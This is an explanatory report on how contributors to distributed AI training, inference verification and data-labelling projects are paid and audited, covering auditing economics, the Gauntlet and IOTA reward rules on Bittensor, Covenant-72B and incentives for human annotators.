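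For paid contributors, the requester can pay only for results that it has audited and found correct, which requires auditing slightly more than c/W, or 40 percent, of them. It can also pay for every result that doesn't fail an audit and fine contributors whose results do, which requires auditing 10 percent if the fine is 30. If an audit costs A, the average cost per task is 0.4 × (A + 10) under the first rule and 0.1 × A + 10 under the second, so paying only for audited work is cheaper when an audit costs less than 20. The saving comes at the contributors' expense, since they go unpaid for six tasks in ten and barely cover their costs on average.

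Both rules require the requester to keep auditing at the promised rate. Fernández Anta and colleagues show that if the requester can also choose whether to audit, universal honesty is an equilibrium only when audits cost nothing, because once everyone is honest, each audit costs money and finds no cheating.

### Why checkers stop checking

The same problem arises when a project has other contributors check the work. Blockchain researchers call it the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) explain in *It Takes Two* that if a system deters all cheating, a checker does best to report "correct" without looking, but if nobody looks, cheating becomes profitable again. They prove that if checkers report only pass or fail, honest work always passes and checking has a cost, no payment scheme can create an equilibrium in which both sides are always honest.

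A bounty for catching cheats doesn't make checking worthwhile when cheating is rare enough. If a check costs 4 and the bounty is 100, checking pays only when at least 4 percent of results are false. A bounty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.4 percent, but no finite bounty lowers it to zero. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) makes the same point about checking the work of training AI models. Bitcoin miners who stop to check other people's blocks risk falling behind in the race for the next one. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame this weak incentive to check for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the network.

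A requester can make its promise to audit credible by using a public random number to choose which jobs to audit. In Lin and Zhang's system, this number is released only after contributors have submitted their results, so they can't tell in advance which jobs will be audited. Anyone can work out whether the requester skipped an audit.

A project can keep checkers working by planting errors for them to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, secretly requires the person solving a task to submit a wrong answer about one time in a thousand, and pays a jackpot to a checker who catches it. If a check costs 4, the jackpot has to be at least 4,000 for a lone checker to break even. TrueBit funds the jackpots with a tax on requesters, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the task.

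Large jackpots also encourage fraud. Someone could submit a wrong answer under one name and report it under another. If they gave up a deposit of 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, to collect an expected jackpot of 1,000, they would gain 990. TrueBit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. A requester whom everyone trusts can plant errors for far less money. It could plant errors in a tenth of the results and pay 40 for each one found, an average of 4 per check.

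Projects without a trusted party can compare checkers' reports. This also works for questions of opinion, which have no known answer. Zhao and colleagues combine this comparison with planted errors. In their scheme, if the other checkers are honest, a checker who does the work covers its cost on average, and one who reports without checking can't expect a profit.

Another solution is to have checkers report a numerical result instead of just pass or fail. *VeriLLM* (2025) does this with several checkers who each rerun an AI model, on the assumption that someone who skipped the work is unlikely to guess a number close to the right one. This works only if checkers can't copy each other's numbers.

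### One person with several accounts

Identity splitting can pay even when all the work is real. Suppose Ana runs ten machines that each do 1 unit of work, and ninety other people run one such machine each. With a reward of 100, Ana collects:

| How the project divides the reward | Ana registers once | Ana registers ten times |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to work | 10 | 10 |
| Equally between accounts | 1.10 | 10 |
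| In proportion to the square root of work | 3.39 | 10 |
| In proportion to the square of work | 52.63 | 10 |

With squares, merging pays instead: ten separate owners who registered as one would raise their combined pay from 10 to 52.63.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that proportional sharing is the only rule that treats all accounts alike, always pays out the whole reward, and gives nobody a reason to split or merge accounts. The argument starts with a hundred accounts that each do 1 unit of work and share a reward of 100. Equal work must earn equal pay, so each account gets 1. If the rule paid a ten-unit account more than 10, ten of the small accounts would gain by merging. If it paid less than 10, the owner of the large account would gain by splitting it.

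A requester that may keep part of the reward can also pay everyone the same fraction of their proportional share, as long as that fraction never falls when total work rises. Adding a fictitious contributor, as Xu and colleagues proposed for phone-sensing projects, meets this condition.

If a lottery awards the whole prize to one person and contributors dislike risk, no rule prevents both splitting and merging. Under any rule that discourages splitting, two small contributors would rather pool their chances, as miners do. Chen and colleagues show that proportional sharing prevents both if the project divides the reward instead of holding a lottery.

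Cheats can also use extra accounts to escape a bad record. Projects can make this less attractive by giving new accounts little trust. For example, BOINC replicates their jobs, and Lin and Zhang audit newcomers more often.

### Checking AI computation

Comparing results is harder for AI models because machines that do the work correctly can still get different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition, which differs between graphics cards. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next word, and produced 80 different answers.

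In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) propose refereed re-execution, in which two or more providers run the same job and a referee resolves any difference in their results. The referee compares records of their intermediate steps, finds the first operation on which they disagree, and recomputes only that one. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and it identifies the correct result if at least one provider is honest. A cryptographic proof could also show that a provider ran the right program, but they estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself.

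Checking a job by having two providers run it works only if honest machines agree exactly, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order in which numbers are added. On a data-centre graphics card, the software adds about 60 percent to the running time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 98 to 126 percent for one with 8 billion. With two providers, the total computing time is about three to four and a half times that of a single ordinary run. On a smaller card with 16 gigabytes of memory, the software adds 218 to 374 percent for the 1-billion model, which is discouraging for projects that use home computers. Duplicating only a random tenth of the jobs would avoid most of the second provider's work, but every job would still need the slower software because providers can't know which ones the project will check.

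Fingerprints need much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues have the provider save a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal state for every 32 tokens (word fragments) it writes, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond per token. A checker later runs the finished text through the same model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small differences. Checking is faster than writing the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. In tests, the method caught every substituted model and altered prompt and raised no false alarms. However, Ong and colleagues chose the tolerances after looking at the errors in those tests, so unfamiliar hardware could still cause false alarms.

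A provider can fool this method by writing the text with a cheap model and running the expensive one over it once to make the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues address this by fixing the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. A checker who uses the same numbers gets the same token more than 98 percent of the time, so a provider can substitute little other text. Their method adds no work for the provider, and 300 tokens are enough to tell a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter almost perfectly. Subtler changes are harder to detect when the provider and the checker use different graphics cards.

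Both methods reduce the work of auditing, but someone must still rerun the model, so the project still has to motivate checkers. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the rerun with a few short proofs. The live network in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* instead scores contributors by how their work affects the model's errors.

False alarms limit how heavily a project can rely on held-back earnings. Suppose a project audits a fraction q of tasks, the audits catch 90 percent of cheats but also flag 1 percent of honest work, and anyone flagged loses all the earnings held back, E. If cheating saves the whole wage W, deterring it requires q × 0.9 × E to be at least W. An honest contributor then loses an average of q × 0.01 × E per task, or at least 1.1 percent of the wage. Lin and Zhang calculate that if honest contributors will accept a loss of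 no more than 1 percent, audits can flag at most 0.9 percent of honest work. Holding earnings for longer doesn't help, because it reduces the number of audits needed but increases the loss from each false alarm by the same factor.

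## How are people who lend hardware for AI paid, and has it worked?

Training a language model changes its parameters a little at a time until it predicts the next word of a text well. When many machines train one model over the internet, each keeps a copy and computes an update from its own batch of text. The update is a list of small changes that would reduce the model's errors on that text. The machines then exchange and average their updates, and each applies the average to its copy, so all the copies match before the next round.

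Exchanging model updates takes far longer over home connections than inside a data centre. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by the research group Epoch AI, puts typical home upload speeds at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, machines that sent full updates after every batch would need about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters. Projects therefore let each machine train alone for many steps between exchanges and send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each.

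These shortcuts make the training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Eight machines that train separately between exchanges waste about a third of their computing. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. By the same rule, doubling the number of machines increases useful computing by only about 75 percent. Each contributor's work is therefore worth less to the project as others join, even before any reward is divided among them.

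### How Gauntlet scores an update

A requester can't tell whether a model update is useful by looking at it. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes Gauntlet, in which validators score each update by testing its effect on the model. Validators must deposit tokens to take part. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, which consists of many "subnets", each with its own AI task. Bittensor pays contributors in newly issued tokens.

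Contributors must publish their updates during a short period at the end of each round. A validator then measures the model's error on a random sample of text, applies one contributor's update to a copy of the model and measures the error again. The drop in error is that contributor's score for the round. If the error is 3.000 before Ana's update and 2.998 after it, she scores 0.002. A useless update can raise the error, which gives a negative score.

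The validators in the live run could test only five contributors per round, and the scores varied widely even when a contributor did the same work each time. The order of contributors within a round was more reliable, so Gauntlet ranks those it has tested and uses the rankings to adjust each one's long-term rating, much as chess ratings change after a game. In a simulation, a contributor who processed 800,000 tokens a round soon had a clearly higher rating than one who processed 400,000. A contributor whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date fell behind in the ratings.

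Everyone can see the published updates, so Ben could copy Ana's instead of running his machine. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor different text to train on. An honest contributor's update should reduce the error more on that text than on other text, because the machine has just trained on it. Ana's update, copied by Ben, should do no better on Ben's text than on other text. The validator records +1 when the error falls more on the assigned text and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average. If Ana passes nine tests in ten, her average is about 0.8, while Ben's is close to zero. Gauntlet multiplies the rating by this average, so copying earns almost nothing. The same check works against someone who registers several accounts and submits one update from all of them.

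Validators also check a larger group with tests that take less computation. They look for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and for machines whose copy of the model is more than three steps out of date. Each failure multiplies the contributor's running average by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut it by about two thirds.

Gauntlet then converts the scores into pay by subtracting the lowest score from everyone's, squaring the results and dividing the reward in proportion to the squares. The project applies only the 15 highest scorers' updates to the model, each with equal weight. Someone in sixteenth place can therefore earn tokens for an unused update, which keeps a replacement ready if one of the fifteen drops out.

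The first live run, which produced the model with 1.2 billion parameters, lasted 20,000 rounds. The team also trained a similar model in the conventional way and compared the two:

| Test | Model trained with Gauntlet | Conventionally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage should end) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

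The two models' scores are nearly identical, but the open network may have needed up to two thirds more text to reach that quality. Its contributors processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, while the conventional model trained on 120 billion. The network's model improved faster than the conventional one in the first half of the run, which suggests that contributors responded to the reward by processing more than the 400,000 tokens a round that the standard program aimed for.

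### What squaring does to small contributors

Suppose five contributors have scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and share a reward of 100:

| Score | Pay in proportion to score | Pay after subtracting the lowest score | Pay under Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 26.7 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 40 | 53.3 |

The top contributor scores 2.5 times as high as the second-lowest contributor and earns 16 times as much. The lowest scorer earns nothing, no matter how good its update was.

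The Gauntlet team chose squaring to encourage people to register a few strong machines instead of many weak ones, so that someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) would use all ten to produce one good update. This discourages identity splitting and suits the training method, which loses less efficiency with fewer, larger contributors. But squaring also discourages the small contributors an open network is supposed to attract.

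Squaring also makes the outcome less stable. If scores rose in proportion to work, Gauntlet would be a contest with r = 2, which supports at most two active contributors when everyone has the same constant costs. Subtracting the lowest score before squaring makes the rule even steeper. If the lowest score is 10, a contributor who raises a score of 30 by 1 percent raises the squared result by about 3 percent. But doubling the amount of text probably doesn't double a contributor's rating, which would make the rule less steep.

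Limited hardware can keep more people participating, but only while extra hardware is hard to get. Suppose fifteen contributors share 100 in proportion to the square of their work, each unit of work costs 1, and each machine can do at most 5 units. If all fifteen run at full capacity, each collects 6.67 and keeps 1.67 after costs. Anyone who cuts back to 4 units keeps only 0.37, so nobody wants to do less. But a contributor who rents a second machine and does 10 units collects 22.2 and keeps 12.2. If a second contributor does the same, those still doing 5 units collect only 4.76 each, which is less than their costs.

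### Paying for work instead of results

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes another Bittensor subnet that replaced winner-takes-all rewards with pay in proportion to work. Under the old rule, contributors had produced models with up to 14 billion parameters by August 2024. According to the paper, the subnet abandoned that rule because it encouraged people to hoard models and because every contributor needed hardware that could hold an entire model.

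IOTA divides one model among its contributors, giving each a few consecutive layers. Each machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next machine, and corrections travel back in reverse order. No machine has to hold the whole model, so contributors could use home graphics cards as well as data-centre hardware.

A validator checks the work by picking a contributor at random, rerunning part of their training and comparing the results. Contributors don't know when a validator is checking them. Each correct pass of corrections through a contributor's layers earns the same score, and the subnet divides its tokens among contributors in proportion to their scores.

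Each score expires after a set time. If scores last longer, each contributor holds more of them and pay is steadier, but someone who has stopped doing good work keeps earning for longer. In simulations, scores that lasted less than ten hours gave stable pay only if the machines synchronised several times an hour.

IOTA also checks the averaging of updates by dividing the job into slices and giving each slice to a different pair of machines, so every machine shares one slice with every other. A dishonest machine's results differ from those of all its partners. If five of fifty machines fail, the project loses only the 10 slices, out of 1,225, for which both partners failed.

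The disadvantage is that contributors have to train in exactly the prescribed way, or the validator's rerun won't match. The IOTA team acknowledges that this prevents contributors from improving the method. Under Gauntlet they can choose extra data or adjust their settings, because only the effect on the model counts. A requester who mainly needs hardware has reason to prefer IOTA's steadier pay, but there is more reason to reward results if the goal is better methods.

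IOTA's published evidence is too limited to show which rule trains better models. Its experiments on compressing the data sent between machines used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 400 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a normal training run uses. The team planned to launch the system on the main network in June 2025.

### Covenant-72B

Gauntlet's largest test was training a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and the training used an average of 16.9 of those updates, with a limit of 20 per round.

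The project expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, expensive data-centre processors. Each machine trained alone for 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. The machines therefore spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with 82 percent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run whose organisers chose who could join.

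The run used about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. MMLU, one of the tests below, asks multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | How it was trained | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, approved contributors | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet, approved contributors | 24.2% | 63.7% |
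| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, open to anyone | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 Diamond | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as models of its size trained in data centres, although it trained on roughly half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B. The models also used different data and training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, notes that LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and that Covenant-72B used only about 160 chips, while the most advanced models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

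At one point participation was so low that the team had to extend the training schedule. They kept the learning rate (which controls the size of each change to the model) constant for about 450 rounds, or roughly a week, instead of lowering it as planned. Lidin and colleagues credit the reward for quickly bringing in replacements when contributors left.

The open design also wasted work, as almost a third of the submitted updates went unused. Some came from contributors waiting in reserve, but many of the others probably failed the quality checks, since on average three of the 20 places were empty. At the reported batch sizes, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days. If renting a B200 cost $3 an hour, the contributors' hardware would have cost at least $1.1 million over that time, including about $350,000 for updates that the model didn't use. Contributors who expect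 some of their work to be rejected will join only if the pay for the rest makes up for it.

### When the developer left

Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a network that was supposed to have no single owner. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments on his own. According to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*, he acknowledged selling some of his holdings in the subnets. He said that those subnets were not running and that the sales were less than 1 percent of his total investment.

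Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. It reached a low of about $253 and was trading near $270 the next day. By 8 June it was around $200, according to BanklessTimes' *Bittensor TAO Price Targets $240 Reclaim as Fundamentals Build* (2026). The departure may not explain all of the later fall.

The effect on Covenant's contributors was larger because each subnet pays contributors in its own token. The token of Templar, the subnet that had trained Covenant-72B, lost almost 63 percent of its value in a day. Anyone still earning it would have needed costs below 37 percent of the previous day's pay to avoid a loss. Under free entry, costs take up most of the reward, so few contributors would normally have costs that low.

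But the token had also risen about 400 percent in the month before the announcement. A contributor who earned $100 a day before that rise would have earned about $500 at the peak and $185 after the crash for the same number of tokens. People who bought or rented hardware at the peak were much worse off than those who joined earlier. Bitcoin miners face the same problem when the price falls, but a training network also depends on the organisation that maintains the project. If that organisation leaves, contributors may have no model to work on.

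### The return of winner-takes-all

The subnet restarted within days under a new name, Teutonic. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), from the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, explains that a new rule gave the whole reward to the owner of the best model until someone submitted a better one. Steeves, who said he had written the original Templar mechanism, argued that it forced everyone to use the same hardware and left them few ways to improve the model. The new rule let contributors use any machine, data or method.

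dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the resulting model, describes a competition that ran for 70 days from 2 June 2026. Contributors started from the current best model, trained it further and submitted the result. The system compared each challenger with the current winner on the same text, and the challenger won only if it reduced the error by more than 0.0015 with high statistical confidence.

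Of 2,163 challengers, 203 won. If the network kept the original payment rule, more than nine in ten earned nothing, and the average winner held the top position for about eight hours. The final model, with 8.6 billion parameters, averages 62.3 percent on eleven tests. Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times as large, averages 57.6 percent. The developers do not identify the training datasets or say whether they checked them for test questions, so the final model may have scored higher partly because it saw test questions in training. Newer data and a newer model design may also have helped.

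The competition avoids one of the problems that led IOTA to abandon winner-takes-all pay, because each winning entry becomes the next starting point. But contributors still have an incentive to hold improvements back. Suppose Ana finds a way to reduce the error by 0.006, four times the required margin. She could submit all of it at once, or submit just enough to win and save the rest for when someone overtakes her. Holding some back gives her more chances to earn the reward, but the project gets the rest of the improvement later, and she risks someone else making the same discovery while she waits.

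### What an idle machine can earn

Large training runs mostly exclude home computers, but running a finished model requires much less coordination. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project that used more than 800 machines to improve a model through trial and error. Most generated answers to problems, and a smaller group trained the model on the graded answers. The machines generating answers could use a copy of the model that was a few training steps out of date, so slow connections mattered less. Those machines supplied four times as much computing power as the ones doing the training.

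Whether this is worthwhile for an owner depends first on the cost of electricity. A graphics card that draws 300 watts all day uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs $1.22 at 17 cents each. If the card cost $1,600 and lasts four years, the hardware adds about $1.10 a day. Someone who already owns the card profits from any pay above $1.22 a day, while someone who would have to buy it needs more than $2.32. Owners of idle machines will therefore accept pay too low to cover new hardware, unless heavy use wears their cards out sooner.

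If a network splits a fixed reward among hardware owners, earnings fall as more owners join. Suppose it pays out $20,000 a day and everyone has the same card. With 5,000 owners, each collects $4 a day and keeps $2.78 after electricity. If nothing stops others from joining, the number of owners can rise to about 16,400. Each then collects $1.22, which only covers electricity, so only people with cheaper electricity still gain.

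A set price per job gives the same result when there aren't enough jobs. Suppose a network pays $5 for a full day's work but has enough customers to keep only a quarter of its machines busy. The average owner collects $1.25 a day and spends about $0.31 on electricity for the jobs, plus the cost of power while the card is idle. If the number of machines doubles but the number of jobs doesn't change, the average owner collects about $0.63, even though the advertised price is still $5.

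### How large these networks can become

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing used in internet-based training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for the most advanced models. The largest active network Epoch AI found was Templar, which supplied about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, around 300 times less than a leading data centre. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen this decade.

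Growth may already have slowed. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 used in late 2024, or about fivefold growth a year between the two runs. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, but at that rate the gap would not close.

In principle, there are plenty of chips. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, while the largest data centres hold only about 300,000 each. Many chips are idle for long periods. Folding@home's peak computing rate, sustained for 100 days, would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin has, could reach 3 × 10²⁷.

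Persuading hardware owners to contribute is the harder problem. The companies with the most chips can train more efficiently in their own data centres, so Epoch AI expects training over the internet to remain the work of smaller companies. Many people volunteered their hardware in response to a pandemic, but unpaid AI projects such as CrowdGPT have not yet shown that they can attract as many.

As with any shared reward, contributors to a paid network won't keep spending more than the project pays out. Renting 300,000 H100s at $2 an hour would cost $14.4 million a day. At their peak in April 2026, all of Templar's tokens together were worth a little over $150 million, enough to pay that rent for about ten days even if the project could have sold every token at the market price. Bitcoin miners share about $35 million a day, mostly in new coins that investors are willing to buy. A training network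 would need similar demand for its token, or customers who pay for its models, to recruit a comparable amount of hardware.

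## How should people who label data or write test questions be paid?

A project that trains a model over the internet can test each contributor's update by measuring whether it reduces the model's errors, but it can't test an opinion about which of two chatbot answers is more helpful this way. AI companies still buy many such judgements. Some workers choose the better of two answers or mark objects in photographs. Others write example answers, write questions that AI systems get wrong, or try to make a chatbot break its own rules.

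A requester can check a computation by rerunning it, because it has one right result. But two careful people can disagree about whether an answer is useful, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a worker is paying attention. When the task is to make a model fail, anyone can see that the model failed, but not whether the failure is new, so a worker paid per failure can submit many small variations on one trick.

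Software is an exception because a computer can test whether code runs. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals to write ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer good.

### Paying by the hour or by the item

Suppose a careful yes/no label takes three minutes and some effort, while a guess takes ten seconds and no effort. At 1.80 per label, a careful worker earns 36 an hour and a guesser earns 648. An hourly wage of 36 removes the reward for rushing, but a worker who guesses and then sits idle still earns as much as a careful one. Mercor, a company that sells training data, requires its workers to install monitoring software, according to 凤凰网. Such software can record time and activity more easily than it can detect whether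 an answer was thoughtful.

Paying workers less can end up costing more if their work is careless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired people to decide what the word "they" referred to in a set of sentences. They discarded the work of 23 of their 41 online workers but had to pay all of them, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. The students were right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for online workers who described themselves as experts in English, but the student sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

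### Checking against known answers

A requester can mix in items whose answers it already knows. Suppose a tenth of the items are like this, and a worker gains 30 for each one labeled correctly and loses 30 for each one labeled incorrectly. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time averages 1.80 per label over all items, or 0.90 after the cost of effort. Someone who guesses averages zero. These averages don't depend on what other workers do, but the requester has to pay for reliable answers to the test items and learns nothing new from them.

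Workers must also be unable to spot the test items. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of check with 90 workers on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for online studies. One kind contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The other looked like an ordinary item, a choice between two AI answers, but had an obvious best choice. Workers who passed all the checks were more accurate on the remaining items than those who failed at least one, and the gap was larger for the checks that looked like ordinary items. Those checks were therefore better at finding careful workers, but this doesn't show whether a bonus makes anyone more careful.

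One way to find items with obvious answers is to use a model trained to predict people's preferences. On most of the six datasets tested, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched people's choices more than 90 percent of the time.

If the bonus depends on passing a test, workers have a reason to do just enough to pass. A longer test measures their care more precisely, but it also lets them aim closer to the pass mark. As a result, Liu, Cai and colleagues prove, the requester's loss because they can't observe effort shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. Going from 25 test items to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

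A bonus also can't help much if workers are already doing their best. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how well people judged the accuracy of AI output, with and without a bonus for being right. They were right 67.3 percent of the time without the bonus and 68.9 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who also had search results and evidence to help them, the figures were 73.3 percent without the bonus and 72.4 percent with it, though this comparison is less clean because the assisted sessions with a bonus took place a week later than the others.

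Most requesters have little evidence to guide the size of a bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 88 papers on people making decisions with AI and finds that 41 mention only a base payment. Where researchers did offer a bonus, they set the maximum by rule of thumb.

### Paying for agreement with a peer

A requester who doesn't know the correct answers can compare workers' answers with each other. Paying for agreement alone fails because workers can all answer "yes" to every question and always agree. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solves this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway.

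Suppose Ana and Ben both label photo 7, Ana alone labels photo 8, and Ben alone labels photo 9. Ana gains 1 point if their labels for photo 7 match, and loses 1 point if her label for photo 8 matches his for photo 9. If both always answer "yes", her total is 0. Her total is also 0 on average if either of them guesses.

Now suppose that the correct answer is "yes" for half the photos and that a worker who makes an effort is right 80 percent of the time. Two such workers agree on a shared photo when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their answers to two different photos match half the time. The average score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

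The requester multiplies the score by a bonus B. If a share s of the peers make an effort, a worker who does the same earns 0.18·s·B on average and pays the cost of effort, c. A worker who guesses earns nothing. Effort therefore pays only if

s > c/(0.18·B).

With a bonus of 10 and a cost of 0.90, more than half of the peers must be working. A larger bonus lowers this tipping point but costs more:

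| Bonus | Bonus divided by cost of effort | Share of peers above which effort pays | Average pay per label if everyone works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 50% | 1.80 |
| 20 | 22.2 | 25% | 3.60 |
| 50 | 55.6 | 10% | 9.00 |

No bonus brings the tipping point down to zero. If nobody else tries, a worker who does scores nothing and still bears an effort cost of 0.90, so nobody trying is always an equilibrium. However, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium, including this one, pays workers more than the one in which everyone works and reports honestly, as long as workers can't tell tasks apart in advance.

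A few trusted workers can remove the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. If a tenth of Ana's peers are trusted workers who are right 80 percent of the time, effort earns her 0.018·B more than guessing on average, even when everyone else guesses, so a bonus B above 50 makes effort worthwhile. The payment formula is the same for every peer, so it doesn't need to identify the trusted ones. If a smaller share of peers is trusted, the bonus has to be larger.

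For the same average pay of 1.80 per careful label, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Careful worker keeps, if peers work | Careful worker keeps, if peers guess | Guesser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set price of 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Known answers on a tenth of items, plus or minus 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Agreement with a peer, bonus of 10 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

Paying workers for agreeing with their peers requires at least two people to label each shared item. The duplicate labels are useful because two workers who are each right 80 percent of the time are right 94 percent of the time when they agree.

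The method works badly when nearly all items have the same answer. If 95 percent of photos are harmless and workers are looking for the harmful ones, two careful workers will usually give the same label even when they are looking at different photos. The average score falls from 0.18 to 0.034, and the bonus must exceed 26 for effort to pay.

Scores can also be negative, which workers may not accept. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score, but with a bonus of 10 that would add 10 to the price of each label. Paying workers on their total after a hundred labels is much cheaper, since a careful worker with careful peers would very rarely have a negative total by then.

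### When workers ask a chatbot

Peer agreement assumes that workers' mistakes are unrelated. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists this as a standard condition, along with the assumptions that workers care only about their average pay and effort and can't tell tasks apart beforehand. Workers who copy the same chatbot break the first condition. If every worker does so, they always agree on a shared photo and agree half the time on different photos, for a score of 0.5. With a bonus of 10, each earns 5 per label for no effort, while an honest worker among them keeps 0.90.

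*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used chatbots for open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some people may not have admitted it. Chatbot use may be less common for simple labels, which take little more time to choose than to copy from a chatbot.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers only for agreement that the chatbot's own answers can't explain. Copying the chatbot then earns nothing, but honest work also earns less, because careful workers agree partly on answers the chatbot would also have given. If the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the workers', the average score for honest work falls from 0.18 to about 0.115 when the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, and to 0.034 when it is right 95 percent of the time.

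The same difficulty arises when workers are paid for accuracy and can see an AI's suggestion. Suppose a careful worker is right 95 percent of the time, and checking a suggestion costs the worker 0.90 in effort. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, checking raises accuracy by 15 points, so a bonus of 6 per correct answer covers the effort. If the AI is right 94 percent of the time, checking adds one point, and the bonus has to be 90. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits this result to Bastani and Cachon and proposes a payment rule that avoids the problem.

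A requester could also plant wrong suggestions, as some blockchain projects do to keep their checkers working. If 2 percent of items carried a planted suggestion, a bonus of 48 for correcting each one would make checking worthwhile and cost only about 0.91 per label on average.

### The prize pool of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered it from nearly 1,000 contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Writers entered their questions on a website that first tried them on leading AI models, and only the questions that the models got wrong went to human reviewers. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached review.

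The organisers offered $500,000, divided into 50 prizes of $5,000 and 500 prizes of $500, so at most 550 questions could win money. The writers of the other 1,950 or more questions received only co-authorship of the paper, which the organisers offered to people whose questions they accepted.

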